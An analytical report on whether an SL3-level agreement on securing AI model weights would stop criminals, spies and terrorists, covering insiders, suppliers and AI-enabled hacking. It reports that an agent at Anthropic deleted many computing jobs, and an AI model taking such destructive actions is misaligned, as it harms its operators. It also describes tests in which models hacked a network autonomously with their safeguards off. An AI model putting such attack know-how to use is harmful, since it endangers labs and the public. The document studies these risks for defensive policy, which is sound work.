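There is less evidence about OpenAI's defences than about Anthropic's. The attacksurfaceai newsletter recalls that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude, Anthropic's model, to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. Companies run such programmes so that friendly hackers find flaws first, so that break-in partly shows security work going as intended. Neither case involved a known theft of weights.

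Other American companies set similar limits in the frameworks they published in 2025. xAI claimed enough security to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous category of model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. On RAND's scale, Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL2 for models that could seriously help with chemical or biological weapons, and reserved SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google's actual security may have been better than its recommended minimum, but that minimum was lower than the proposed agreement would require for a model that terrorists might want for a biological attack.

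Little is public about how Chinese labs guard unreleased models, so outsiders can't say with confidence whether those labs are above or below SL3. China has also embraced open-weight models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes, and anyone can download those without stealing them. The blogger at ai.rud.is considers one of them, GLM 5.3, as capable as the restricted American model Mythos 5, but gives no test results. If that is even roughly right, securing Mythos 5 keeps less capability from terrorists than it seems to.

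If a lab publishes its best models, SL3 would protect only the versions the lab has not yet released or has decided to hold back. Two governments could agree on SL3 for every lab and still leave dangerous weights free to download, unless they also agreed on which models labs may publish.

### What an agreement at SL3 would ask of them

The companies settled near SL3 though no treaty required it. Rosen said better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the development of new models. Similarly, Anthropic writes that it leaves states out of scope because defending against them would take more investment than it has managed so far. An agreement that went no further than SL3 would therefore require roughly what these companies already say they are aiming for.

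To reach SL3, Anthropic would still have to take responsibility for the engineers who can reach the weights, and a lab following Google's 2025 minimum for biological risks would have to raise its security by a full level. To show it had reached SL3, any lab would also have to let testers attack each layer from the inside, with the kind of access that RAND lacked when it rated Anthropic.

More than two years ago, RAND estimated that most of the urgent steps would take about a year, but the Financial Times' sources still put both labs no higher than SL3. RAND may have underestimated the work, or the labs may have prioritized other things, as Neuberger's complaint about spending suggests. Attackers have also improved since 2024, so a defence that would have stopped a capable criminal gang then may no longer be enough.

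## Do insiders and suppliers give criminals and spies the same way in?

A gang and an intelligence service can both bribe an engineer or tamper with a software update, and RAND's experts gave the two similar chances of success. Planting an agent inside the lab or pressuring the company is much harder for a gang than for a state. An agreement at SL3 would therefore take away some of a spy service's simplest methods along with the criminals', but the service would still have slower ones.

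### The scores for people and suppliers

RAND sorted its 38 attack vectors into nine categories. Human intelligence, which covers recruiting, coercing and planting people, has five vectors, and supply-chain attacks have three. Tampering with machine-learning components that the lab then uses is closely related, but RAND lists it under AI-specific attacks. Scores for the chance of success run from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent).

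| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Access that the organisation itself approves | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Putting pressure on the organisation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Compromised services and equipment | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromised code that the lab builds on | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromised machine-learning components | 4 | 5 | 5 |
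| Suppliers who hold the lab's information | 2 | 3 | 4 |

For bribery and extortion, a gang gets the same score as a state's routine operation. A state's top-priority operation scores one point more, so it is at most about 1.7 times as likely to succeed as the gang (100 percent against 60). For planting an employee or pressuring the company, the top-priority operation is at least four times as likely to succeed as the gang (80 percent against 20). Compromised services and code look more like bribery, since a gang has at least a 60 percent chance of success and even a lone professional hacker (OC2) has 20 to 40 percent.

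Averaging the scores in each category gives a rough idea of which kinds of attack separate criminals from states.

| Category | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Gap, OC3 to OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Isolated networks, side channels and wiretaps | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Physical access | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Running unauthorised code | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
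| Supply chain | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Bypassing the security system | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Undermining access control | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| AI-specific attacks | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Stolen or guessed credentials | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

Human intelligence has the widest gap of the nine, but it separates criminals from spies less well than that gap suggests. Most of the gap comes from planted employees and pressure on the company, where the difference is four points each. For bribery and extortion, it is only one point. An attacker will choose the method most likely to work, so a gang that cannot place an agent can still try a bribe. The supply-chain gap is smaller than the 1.6-point average for all 38 vectors.

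All these scores assume a poorly defended target, and the gap might be wider or narrower at an SL3 lab. They also describe the most capable actor in each class, and a particular terrorist group might have nobody who could get near a lab engineer, let alone bribe one. RAND's experts disagreed much more about attacks through people and suppliers than about ordinary hacking.

In 2024, RAND gave amateurs (OC1) the lowest score for compromised services and code, but a newer study suggests that software suppliers may now be an easier way in. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2025 thought software supply-chain attacks highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. They considered hardware supply-chain attacks much harder for weak attackers, who lack physical access and relationships with manufacturers. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because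 the newer one asked 20 experts for yes-or-no ratings and dealt with secret techniques rather than weights. Still, an amateur who tampers with a public software package gets into the same lab whether they want to steal weights or techniques.

### An insider who works for someone else

The copy-resistant interface that SL3 requires works the same way whether criminals or spies are paying the employee. At RAND's example limit on output, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years, so a spy service would gain little by being patient.

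SL3's other main defence against insiders, approval by several people, is a weaker barrier because an attacker can bribe or deceive the second person too. If we take the midpoints of RAND's ranges as an illustration, a bribe works 70 percent of the time for a gang or a routine state operation and 90 percent of the time for a top-priority state operation. If a theft requires bribing two employees and the attempts are independent, the chances of success fall to 49 and 81 percent. With three employees, they fall to 34 and 73 percent. Each extra approval therefore reduces a gang's chances more than those of a top-priority state operation, but it reduces a routine state operation's chances as much as a gang's.

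The real chances at a well-guarded lab should be much lower. The attempts also would not be independent, because the first recruit can suggest whom to approach next, and any loyal employee who gets an offer may report it. A gang member who makes an offer in person also risks arrest, while a state can give its officers legal cover.

A state can also give its recruit technical help. The interface at SL3 is software, so a recruit with a tool that exploits a flaw in it might get around the limit on copying. Some of the equipment is cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give someone full remote control of a device, and it gives gangs and states the same score, 4, for planting portable devices. SL3 requires regular searches for those. Unlike a state, a gang usually lacks a ready supply of undisclosed flaws, so SL3 should stop a spy's recruit who acts alone but may not stop one who works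 with a team of state hackers.

A lab could not make an exception for foreign spies, even if both governments wanted it to, because it would have to know which employees were spies, and it would presumably fire any it identified. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that it can be hard to tell a private thief from a spy even after a full trial.

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The material concerned the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. While at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company. He told potential investors that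 he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026 a jury found former Google engineer Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those counts for lack of such evidence but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors failed even though Chhabria had ruled earlier, Courthouse News reported, that they did not have to prove a foreign government sponsored the theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*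 (2026) quotes the judge's view that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities, including Ding's company and an investment firm, that it accuses of taking part in or supporting the theft.

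The jury and the judge heard the same evidence and disagreed about whether Ding had committed espionage. Either way, Google's security staff needed to notice his uploads, which went on for about 11 months. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding took documents, which are far smaller than a frontier model's weights, so the case doesn't show that he could have taken the weights too.

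Ding also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, explaining how he planned to help China get internationally competitive computing power. So a private thief can offer a state material that its intelligence services never asked for. If labs stopped such people, the state would lose that source too, even if none of its own officers were caught.

When a state does pay for an insider, a gang can sometimes afford the same price. In 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, whose officials wanted information about the platform's users. The court ordered him to forfeit $242,000, the value of the payments and a luxury watch he had received. RAND assumes a budget of up to $1 million for an OC3 operation.

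Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not currently cover threats from employees with standing access to the systems that process model weights. If the company closed that gap to comply with an agreement about criminals, the change would also protect against foreign intelligence services that had recruited the same employees.

### Job applicants from North Korea

RAND gave gangs the lowest score for planting a job candidate, but North Korea's remote workers suggest that this may be too low for some jobs. The country has sent thousands of IT workers to apply for remote positions under false or stolen identities, mostly to earn money for the government. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept the employers' laptops at her home, which made the workers seem to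 be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

Some of the North Korean workers take data as well as wages. In January 2025 the FBI warned that they were holding employers' data and code for ransom. That June, US prosecutors said one scheme had given people overseas access to export-controlled data at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

A state runs this operation, but it relies largely on ordinary fraud, and Chapman was a private citizen. A criminal gang could apply for junior remote jobs in much the same way. The background checks and repeated screening at SL3 should make it much harder to get one of the few jobs with access to a frontier model's weights. Those checks could expose a false identity whether a gang or North Korea had invented it. They would be much less likely to expose an agent who applied under their own name with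 a real degree and career.

### Who else can use a weak supplier?

The SL3 benchmark already covers suppliers. RAND wants them to be as secure as the lab, and wants the lab to monitor its whole supply chain, including its air conditioners, so a lab with a badly protected supplier does not meet SL3. Two governments could still exempt suppliers from an agreement, or leave that part unenforced, so that their spies could keep getting in through suppliers. Whether criminals could also get in would depend on the kind of opening.

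Anyone who finds an ordinary flaw can use it. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, giving it the same name as a component of PyTorch, a toolkit that many AI developers use. For about five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux risked getting the false component, which sent login keys and other files to an outside server. The attack didn't require a state's resources, and the person responsible claimed to be a security researcher.

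Criminals can also exploit the same flaws that states have used. In early 2021 a Chinese state-backed group, which Microsoft called Hafnium, was breaking into organisations through undisclosed flaws in Microsoft's email server software, Exchange. Microsoft released patches on 2 March. By 10 March the security company ESET had identified at least ten advanced hacking groups using the flaws, some of which had started before the patches came out. Within days, criminals were also using them to install ransomware. The flaws remained exploitable after they became public because many customers had not yet installed the patches.

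During the Russian operation against SolarWinds, another group, which researchers suspect of working from China, exploited a separate flaw in the same SolarWinds product. A supplier that one intelligence service can break into may well be open to others.

But a careful attacker can build an opening that nobody else can use. XZ Utils is a small compression program included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021, gradually gained its maintainer's trust, and put a backdoor into two versions released in February and March 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. He reported it on 29 March, before most Linux users had received it. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, but many researchers suspected a state because of the patience involved.

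The XZ backdoor worked only for someone with a particular secret key, so a criminal gang without the key could not have used it even if the backdoor had spread around the world. The best reply to the worry about weak suppliers is that a state could insist on good general security at a supplier and keep a backdoor of this kind for itself.

But an intruder can take over an existing weakness instead of building a new one. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers showed that the firewalls had been generating random numbers with a method the NSA had promoted, and that anyone who had chosen a certain constant in it could predict the results. In 2012 intruders had replaced that constant with their own, which would let them decrypt traffic.

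The people who make a state's hacking tools can also sell them. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the sanctions the US imposed in February 2026 on Sergey Zelenyuk and his Russian company, known as Operation Zero, over trade secrets stolen from a US company. Peter Williams, a former executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, had pleaded guilty in October 2025 to selling a Russian broker at least eight components of hacking tools meant only for the US government and selected allies. An agency that relies on a secret opening at a supplier has to trust everyone who knows about it, and any of them might take a bribe.

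### What remains for states

Criminals and states share only some of these ways in. Gangs score above 1 on six of the eight vectors in the human-intelligence and supply-chain categories, so SL3 or a lower level should cover those six. The other two, planted candidates and pressure on the company, should wait until SL4, where RAND adds investor vetting and occasional integrity tests for employees.

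A state can also legally order people and companies to help it, an advantage that the scores partly miss. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and American law allows the government to compel US communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign service working in secret, but RAND warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A supplier in such a country could pass a lab's security checks and still have to obey a secret order.

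States can also intercept hardware on its way to a customer, alter it and send it on. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 include photographs of NSA staff opening packages of Cisco network equipment. A gang would have to find the right shipment, reach it unnoticed and have a working implant ready. SL3 requires labs to consider security when choosing hardware, SL4 adds checks of the code in all devices, and SL5 limits purchases to extremely reliable makers. An agreement that stopped at SL3 would therefore leave much of this method available, and one that stopped at SL4 would leave less.

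Long-term placement is slower, because an agent who starts as a junior engineer may need years to become one of the few people allowed to copy the weights. Even then, the agent would need other people's approval for each copy. An agent already working at a lab when the two governments signed would be especially valuable, because stricter checks on new staff would make a replacement harder to place.

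## Will criminals stay weaker than states as AI improves?

Criminals will probably stay weaker than states, because states get better AI too and have powers that software can't supply. But an agreement at SL3 also requires criminals to stay weak enough for SL3 defences to stop them, and evidence from 2026 suggests that may not last two years.

RAND describes an OC3 operation as ten people working for "several months". If that means six months, they do five years of skilled work in total, against 100 years for an OC4 operation. AI that made each gang member twenty times as productive would therefore give the gang as much labour as a state's routine operation has today. The state could use the same AI to stay twenty times ahead, but a lab with SL3 defences would still face a gang with the labour that RAND thought called for SL4.

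### What AI can replace

AI could supply some of what separates the two classes much more easily than the rest. The right-hand column below is a rough judgement.

| What OC4 has and OC3 lacks | Could AI supply it? |
|---|---|
| Ten times the people, for longer | Largely, for work done on a computer, since many agents can run at once and around the clock |
| Experts from several professions | Largely, for the same kind of work |
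| A ready supply of zero-days | Increasingly |
| Ten times the money | Indirectly, by making each operation cheaper |
| Officers who can approach, plant or pressure people | Only in part |
| Legal cover | No |
| Interception of communications | No |

Zero-days matter most here, because much of what SL4 adds is there to stop attackers who have many. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from a test in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had managed between 14 and 17 percent at each grade. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade, "Elite". (GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the grades are probably rough.)

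Attackers already use AI this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, that included two undergraduates. Its automated search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Some of those may not be real vulnerabilities, but the group also used its own test lab to confirm several unknown flaws in a major security product. Nevo thought in 2024 that a skilled gang might find a zero-day once or twice.

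### What Anthropic saw attackers do

Anthropic concluded in September that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It based this on several cases, including the Changsha group, in which attackers used its model Claude. Anthropic disrupted these operations between December 2025 and August 2026.

Three of the cases involved very different attackers working in similar ways. A Russian espionage operation, whose activity matches public reporting on the group behind the SolarWinds attack, targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from one government agency. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion collective, broke into a software provider and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers. In roughly 34 hours they also collected login tokens covering more than 40 companies,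 and AI agents did nearly all of the work. A single French-speaking activist used stolen access keys for the whole campaign, so the AI cost them nothing. They went after 42 targets, including political parties and media outlets, and got inside at least 14. Anthropic thinks each campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

Anthropic's cases don't support its stronger claim that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between state and non-state attackers. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and it sees only the attackers it catches using Claude, so a state service that runs its own models would not appear. The targets also differed in difficulty. The Russians went after ministries and defence organisations, while many of the activist's victims were ordinary websites, so similar methods don't show that the two attackers are equally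 capable. None of the operations needed a completely new technique, and an SL3 lab should already have dealt with stolen passwords and unpatched equipment.

People also still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the attacks. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. The gap between criminals and states has therefore shrunk more clearly in labour than in judgement.

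A larger sample from the same company points in the same direction. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) assigned risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. Attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the score, explaining about 8 percent of their variation. On this evidence, an attacker doesn't need to be especially skilled to get dangerous help from a model.

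However, the score measures how worrying a case looks and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move between machines inside a network they had already entered, which is much of the work in reaching a lab's weights.

The September report describes one Russian-speaking criminal who sought access to a frontier model. The attacker had earlier stolen data from hotel-booking and financial firms, and had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, enough to cover an entire OC3 budget. The attacker then targeted about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Access to the model would have been less than a copy of its weights, and Anthropic is the only source for how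 close the attempts came. Still, the case shows that criminals now want unreleased models, and that at least one of them could not get in.

### The December test

The cases in Anthropic's report involved models weaker than the best of late 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, describes what stronger models can do. Zero Energy is a simulated network for an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak route for the model to find, but this one had no planted route and followed many standard defensive practices. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

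GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI reported in April that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the best model available then, completed AISI's small and weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts.

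Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions that made the task easier than a real theft. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding, so the test could not show whether the models would have gone undetected. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started with roughly the access an attacker would have after first breaking in. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

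AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Both Astra models did original security research and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its test networks before. Original research matters for the line after SL3 because an attacker limited to known methods has trouble with a target that has fixed its known weaknesses. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the NCSC forecast in 2025 that AI would mostly improve existing methods until 2027. The attacks recorded since then largely fit that forecast, but AISI's result fits it less well.

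An OC3 operation with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000 runs at $168 each, but the comparison is only suggestive. The $168 covers only the use of the model, while RAND's $1 million is an upper bound for the whole operation, including people, infrastructure and initial access. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 Astra could get terabytes of weights out of an SL3 lab at any price. A gang also could not make 6,000 separate attempts on one lab, because one or two failures would probably alert the security team.

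The figure does show that the price of AI will not be what stops a gang. If attacking a real lab took a hundred times as much model use, the AI would still cost less than $17,000. RAND assumes that a lone professional hacker has a budget of $10,000.

### Will safeguards keep these models from criminals?

A criminal cannot simply rent the version AISI tested. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on hacking, and only vetted security professionals can get a more permissive version. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, in the eight months its report covers. Either the stronger safeguards on those models work fairly well or Anthropic missed some cases.

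Open-weight models weaken this protection because users can remove their safeguards. AISI found that the best of them matched the hacking ability closed models had shown about four months earlier, or about seven months earlier on a simulated network attack, The Decoder reports. In AISI's 2025 tests, the delay had been six to ten months. If it stayed at four to seven months, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would become available for anyone to download sometime between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that its finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026, so the delay could grow again.

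The other way to get around GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards is to steal its weights, and a gang that did so could use the model to make its next theft easier.

### What AI does for defenders

Software makers are using the same abilities to find and fix flaws. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system most servers use, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, attributes these figures to the head of the NCSC and adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

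Such repairs could hurt states more than gangs, because a state that has spent years collecting zero-days loses one whenever a vendor fixes it, while a gang usually has few to lose. AI labs have a further advantage because they can test a new model against their own defences before anyone outside has it.

However, Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet let AI work as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an agent breaks something, but a lab that gives an agent power over its systems risks a repeat of the Anthropic incident in which an agent deleted many computing jobs.

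Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers often used cheap open-weight models or bought access from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, so the victims were mostly organisations that had neglected basic security. A well-run lab would have less to fear from these attacks than from the kind of research AISI saw in its test.

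### Where states keep an advantage

States are adopting the same tools as criminals. In the Russian operation, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Guru and colleagues found the highest risk score for a suspected state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 using Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign autonomously.

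States also have older advantages that depend much less on computing. RAND placed nine attacks beyond every non-state attacker, and AI helps most directly with only three of them, because the other six mainly need people, physical access, force or official pressure.

Recruiting insiders is harder to scale than hacking. An AI agent can study a hundred engineers and write each of them a convincing offer in minutes. But anyone who receives an offer may report it, so each additional offer makes discovery more likely. A gang that wants to threaten someone in person or carry a device into a building still has to send somebody who might be arrested.

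RAND's experts already gave gangs a more than 60 percent chance of succeeding with bribery, so criminals may not need AI for that. A gang that bribed an engineer and used AI to find a flaw in the lab's limits on copying would come close to having the mix of recruit and technical team that mostly states could put together in 2024. It still couldn't do slower work, such as placing an agent for years or listening to the lab's communications.

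### Attackers who fit neither class

Some criminals already have a state's help. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's FSB security service with hiring criminal hackers to break into Yahoo, where the intruders stole information on at least 500 million accounts. According to the indictment, one of the hackers also used the access to make money. Other gangs work for themselves, without a state's budget, in countries that leave them alone as long as they attack foreigners. RAND's scores include willingness to take risks, so a gang that does not fear arrest should score higher than an ordinary OC3 attacker on any attack that could send its members to prison.

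Private companies also sell hacking to governments. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, with breaking into email accounts for China's security ministries for a price of $10,000 to $75,000 per inbox. They said i-Soon sometimes worked to order and sometimes stole data before looking for a buyer. Its prices are well within an OC3 budget, and a company that steals data without a buyer lined up might steal model weights the same way. The Changsha group is even harder to classify. Anthropic found that it collected material in line with state priorities and scouted foreign government networks, but does not claim that the Chinese government directed it.

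Gangs can also acquire state tools. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) says that commercial spyware and remote-access software, some of it built for governments, have made sophisticated attacks easier to carry out. Leaked state tools have had the same effect.

North Korea is the opposite case, a state that steals for money. In 2024 the NCSC noted that its hackers do this to get around sanctions and that they also collect intelligence. In late October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool that belonged to Binance. The security executive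 Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that nothing else in the theft had needed AI.

RAND assumes an OC5 operation has a budget of up to $1 billion, so the Binance theft would pay for six. But money does not buy 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, or access built up over decades. Nothing about the theft shows that North Korea has those. Still, months of patient work on people and systems is closer to OC4 than to a gang's usual methods.

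The proposed agreement would not cover North Korea's best operations, however Washington and Beijing sort attackers. If they sort by employer, North Korea counts as a state, and an agreement about criminals and terrorists does not apply to it. If they sort by capacity, its best operations exceed what SL3 is meant to stop, so the agreement does not ask labs to stop them. Yet a government that steals for money might sell a model's weights to anyone who could pay. Neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious reason to accept that risk, and only an agreement that asked labs to meet SL4 would reduce it much.

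### A fixed list after two years

Suppose the two governments signed a list of SL3 controls in December 2026 and left it unchanged until December 2028. AISI measures models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks, in hours of expert work, that they can complete with 80 percent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised that to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models have improved faster than either estimate predicted. Over two years, task length would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. The trend may slow, and longer tasks do not translate directly into more successful thefts, especially where defenders are watching. But even at the slower rate, a gang in 2028 would have far better tools than the one RAND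 had in mind in 2024.

Some controls would protect roughly as well against a gang with good AI as against one without. These include a rule that at most 20 people may copy the weights, a closed room whose machines have no outside connection, searches at the door, and keeping fewer copies of the weights.

Controls that depend on software having no undiscovered flaws would lose effectiveness faster. At SL3 the limit on copying is software, and there are only two independent layers of defence. If a gang could beat each layer 30 percent of the time, it would get through both in 9 percent of attempts. If better AI raised the gang's success rate against each layer to 60 percent, the gang would get through both in 36 percent of attempts. Suppliers could become vulnerable sooner than the labs, because many run older systems. The NCSC expects attackers to be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws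 in outdated technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

After two years, the list would still be useful against careless gangs and most lone insiders, but a lab that followed it to the letter could no longer claim to be safe from a capable gang. An agreement would stay meaningful for longer if it required a result, such as that testers using the best hacking models of the day fail to steal the weights, though the two governments would still have to agree on who tests and how often. Labs would also need to fix the weaknesses testers found before criminals had similar models. Based on the delay AISI measured for open-weight models, labs would have about four to seven months to do so.

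## Would terrorists stay locked out if a state could still steal the weights?

An agreement at SL3 would stop most terrorist groups from stealing weights directly, but a state could still steal them, and a terrorist group could later get them from that state. This is a real risk, since the NSA and the CIA have each lost a large collection of secret hacking tools. However, in late 2026 a terrorist group that wanted a capable model would find it much easier to download one with published weights.

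### From the lab to a state, and then onward

A state that steals a model's weights has to store them under its own security. To benefit from them, it also has to run the model, which takes a data centre, engineers and perhaps a company with experience of large models. Each of these gives more people access to the copy. An agreement about labs would not protect the stolen copy, because the state would presumably deny having it.

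Terrorists could get the state's stolen copy if an insider leaked or sold it, or if someone hacked the agency that held it. The state might also share it with a proxy, such as a gang it protects, or publish the weights to damage the company that made them, since customers have less reason to pay for a model they can download. A company in the state that stole the weights could also fine-tune the model and release it under its own name. Few governments would knowingly arm a terrorist group that might turn on them, so accidental loss seems more likely than a deliberate handover to terrorists.

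Public records offer no basis for estimating how often any of this would happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. The closest precedent is the theft of state hacking tools, which, like weights, are secret files that anyone who gets them can copy.

### What the NSA and the CIA lost

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction tools from the Equation Group, a hacking team that most researchers believe is part of the NSA. No one bought them, and the Shadow Brokers published the tools in stages. In April 2017 they released EternalBlue, which exploits a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret for more than five years. The NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the possible theft, and Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many customers had not installed it.

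Other attackers started using EternalBlue within weeks. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware, which many investigators attribute to North Korea, used it to spread to more than 300,000 computers. The destructive program NotPetya used it in June, and the U.S. Department of Justice later charged Russian military intelligence officers with releasing NotPetya. By September criminals had added EternalBlue to software for stealing from bank accounts.

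Chinese hackers had some of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec's *Buckeye* traces one espionage group's use of them to March 2016. Symantec thinks the group may have rebuilt the tools after capturing network traffic from an NSA attack. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) presents strong evidence that another Chinese group, APT31, had the actual files of an Equation Group exploit more than two years before the leak. APT31 made its own version in 2014. The American defence contractor Lockheed Martin reported that version to Microsoft, so APT31 may have used it against an American target.

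Buckeye seemed to stop operating in mid-2017, but someone kept using its version of the tools until at least September 2018. Symantec suggests that Buckeye may have passed them to an associated group. Schneier (2019), in *Leaked NSA Hacking Tools*, asked whether China and Russia had each stolen the tools from the NSA or one had stolen them from the other, and thought nobody knew.

A single employee stole the CIA's hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a software developer in the agency's hacking unit, had restored his access to a project after being moved off it. Managers noticed, warned him and ordered the removal of his administrator privileges, but he had secretly left an administrator session open. On 20 April 2016 he used it to break into the backups and copy the unit's entire archive of tools, then deleted hundreds of log files. WikiLeaks published the material, known as Vault 7 and Vault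 8, in 26 instalments from March to November 2017. The theft cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*.

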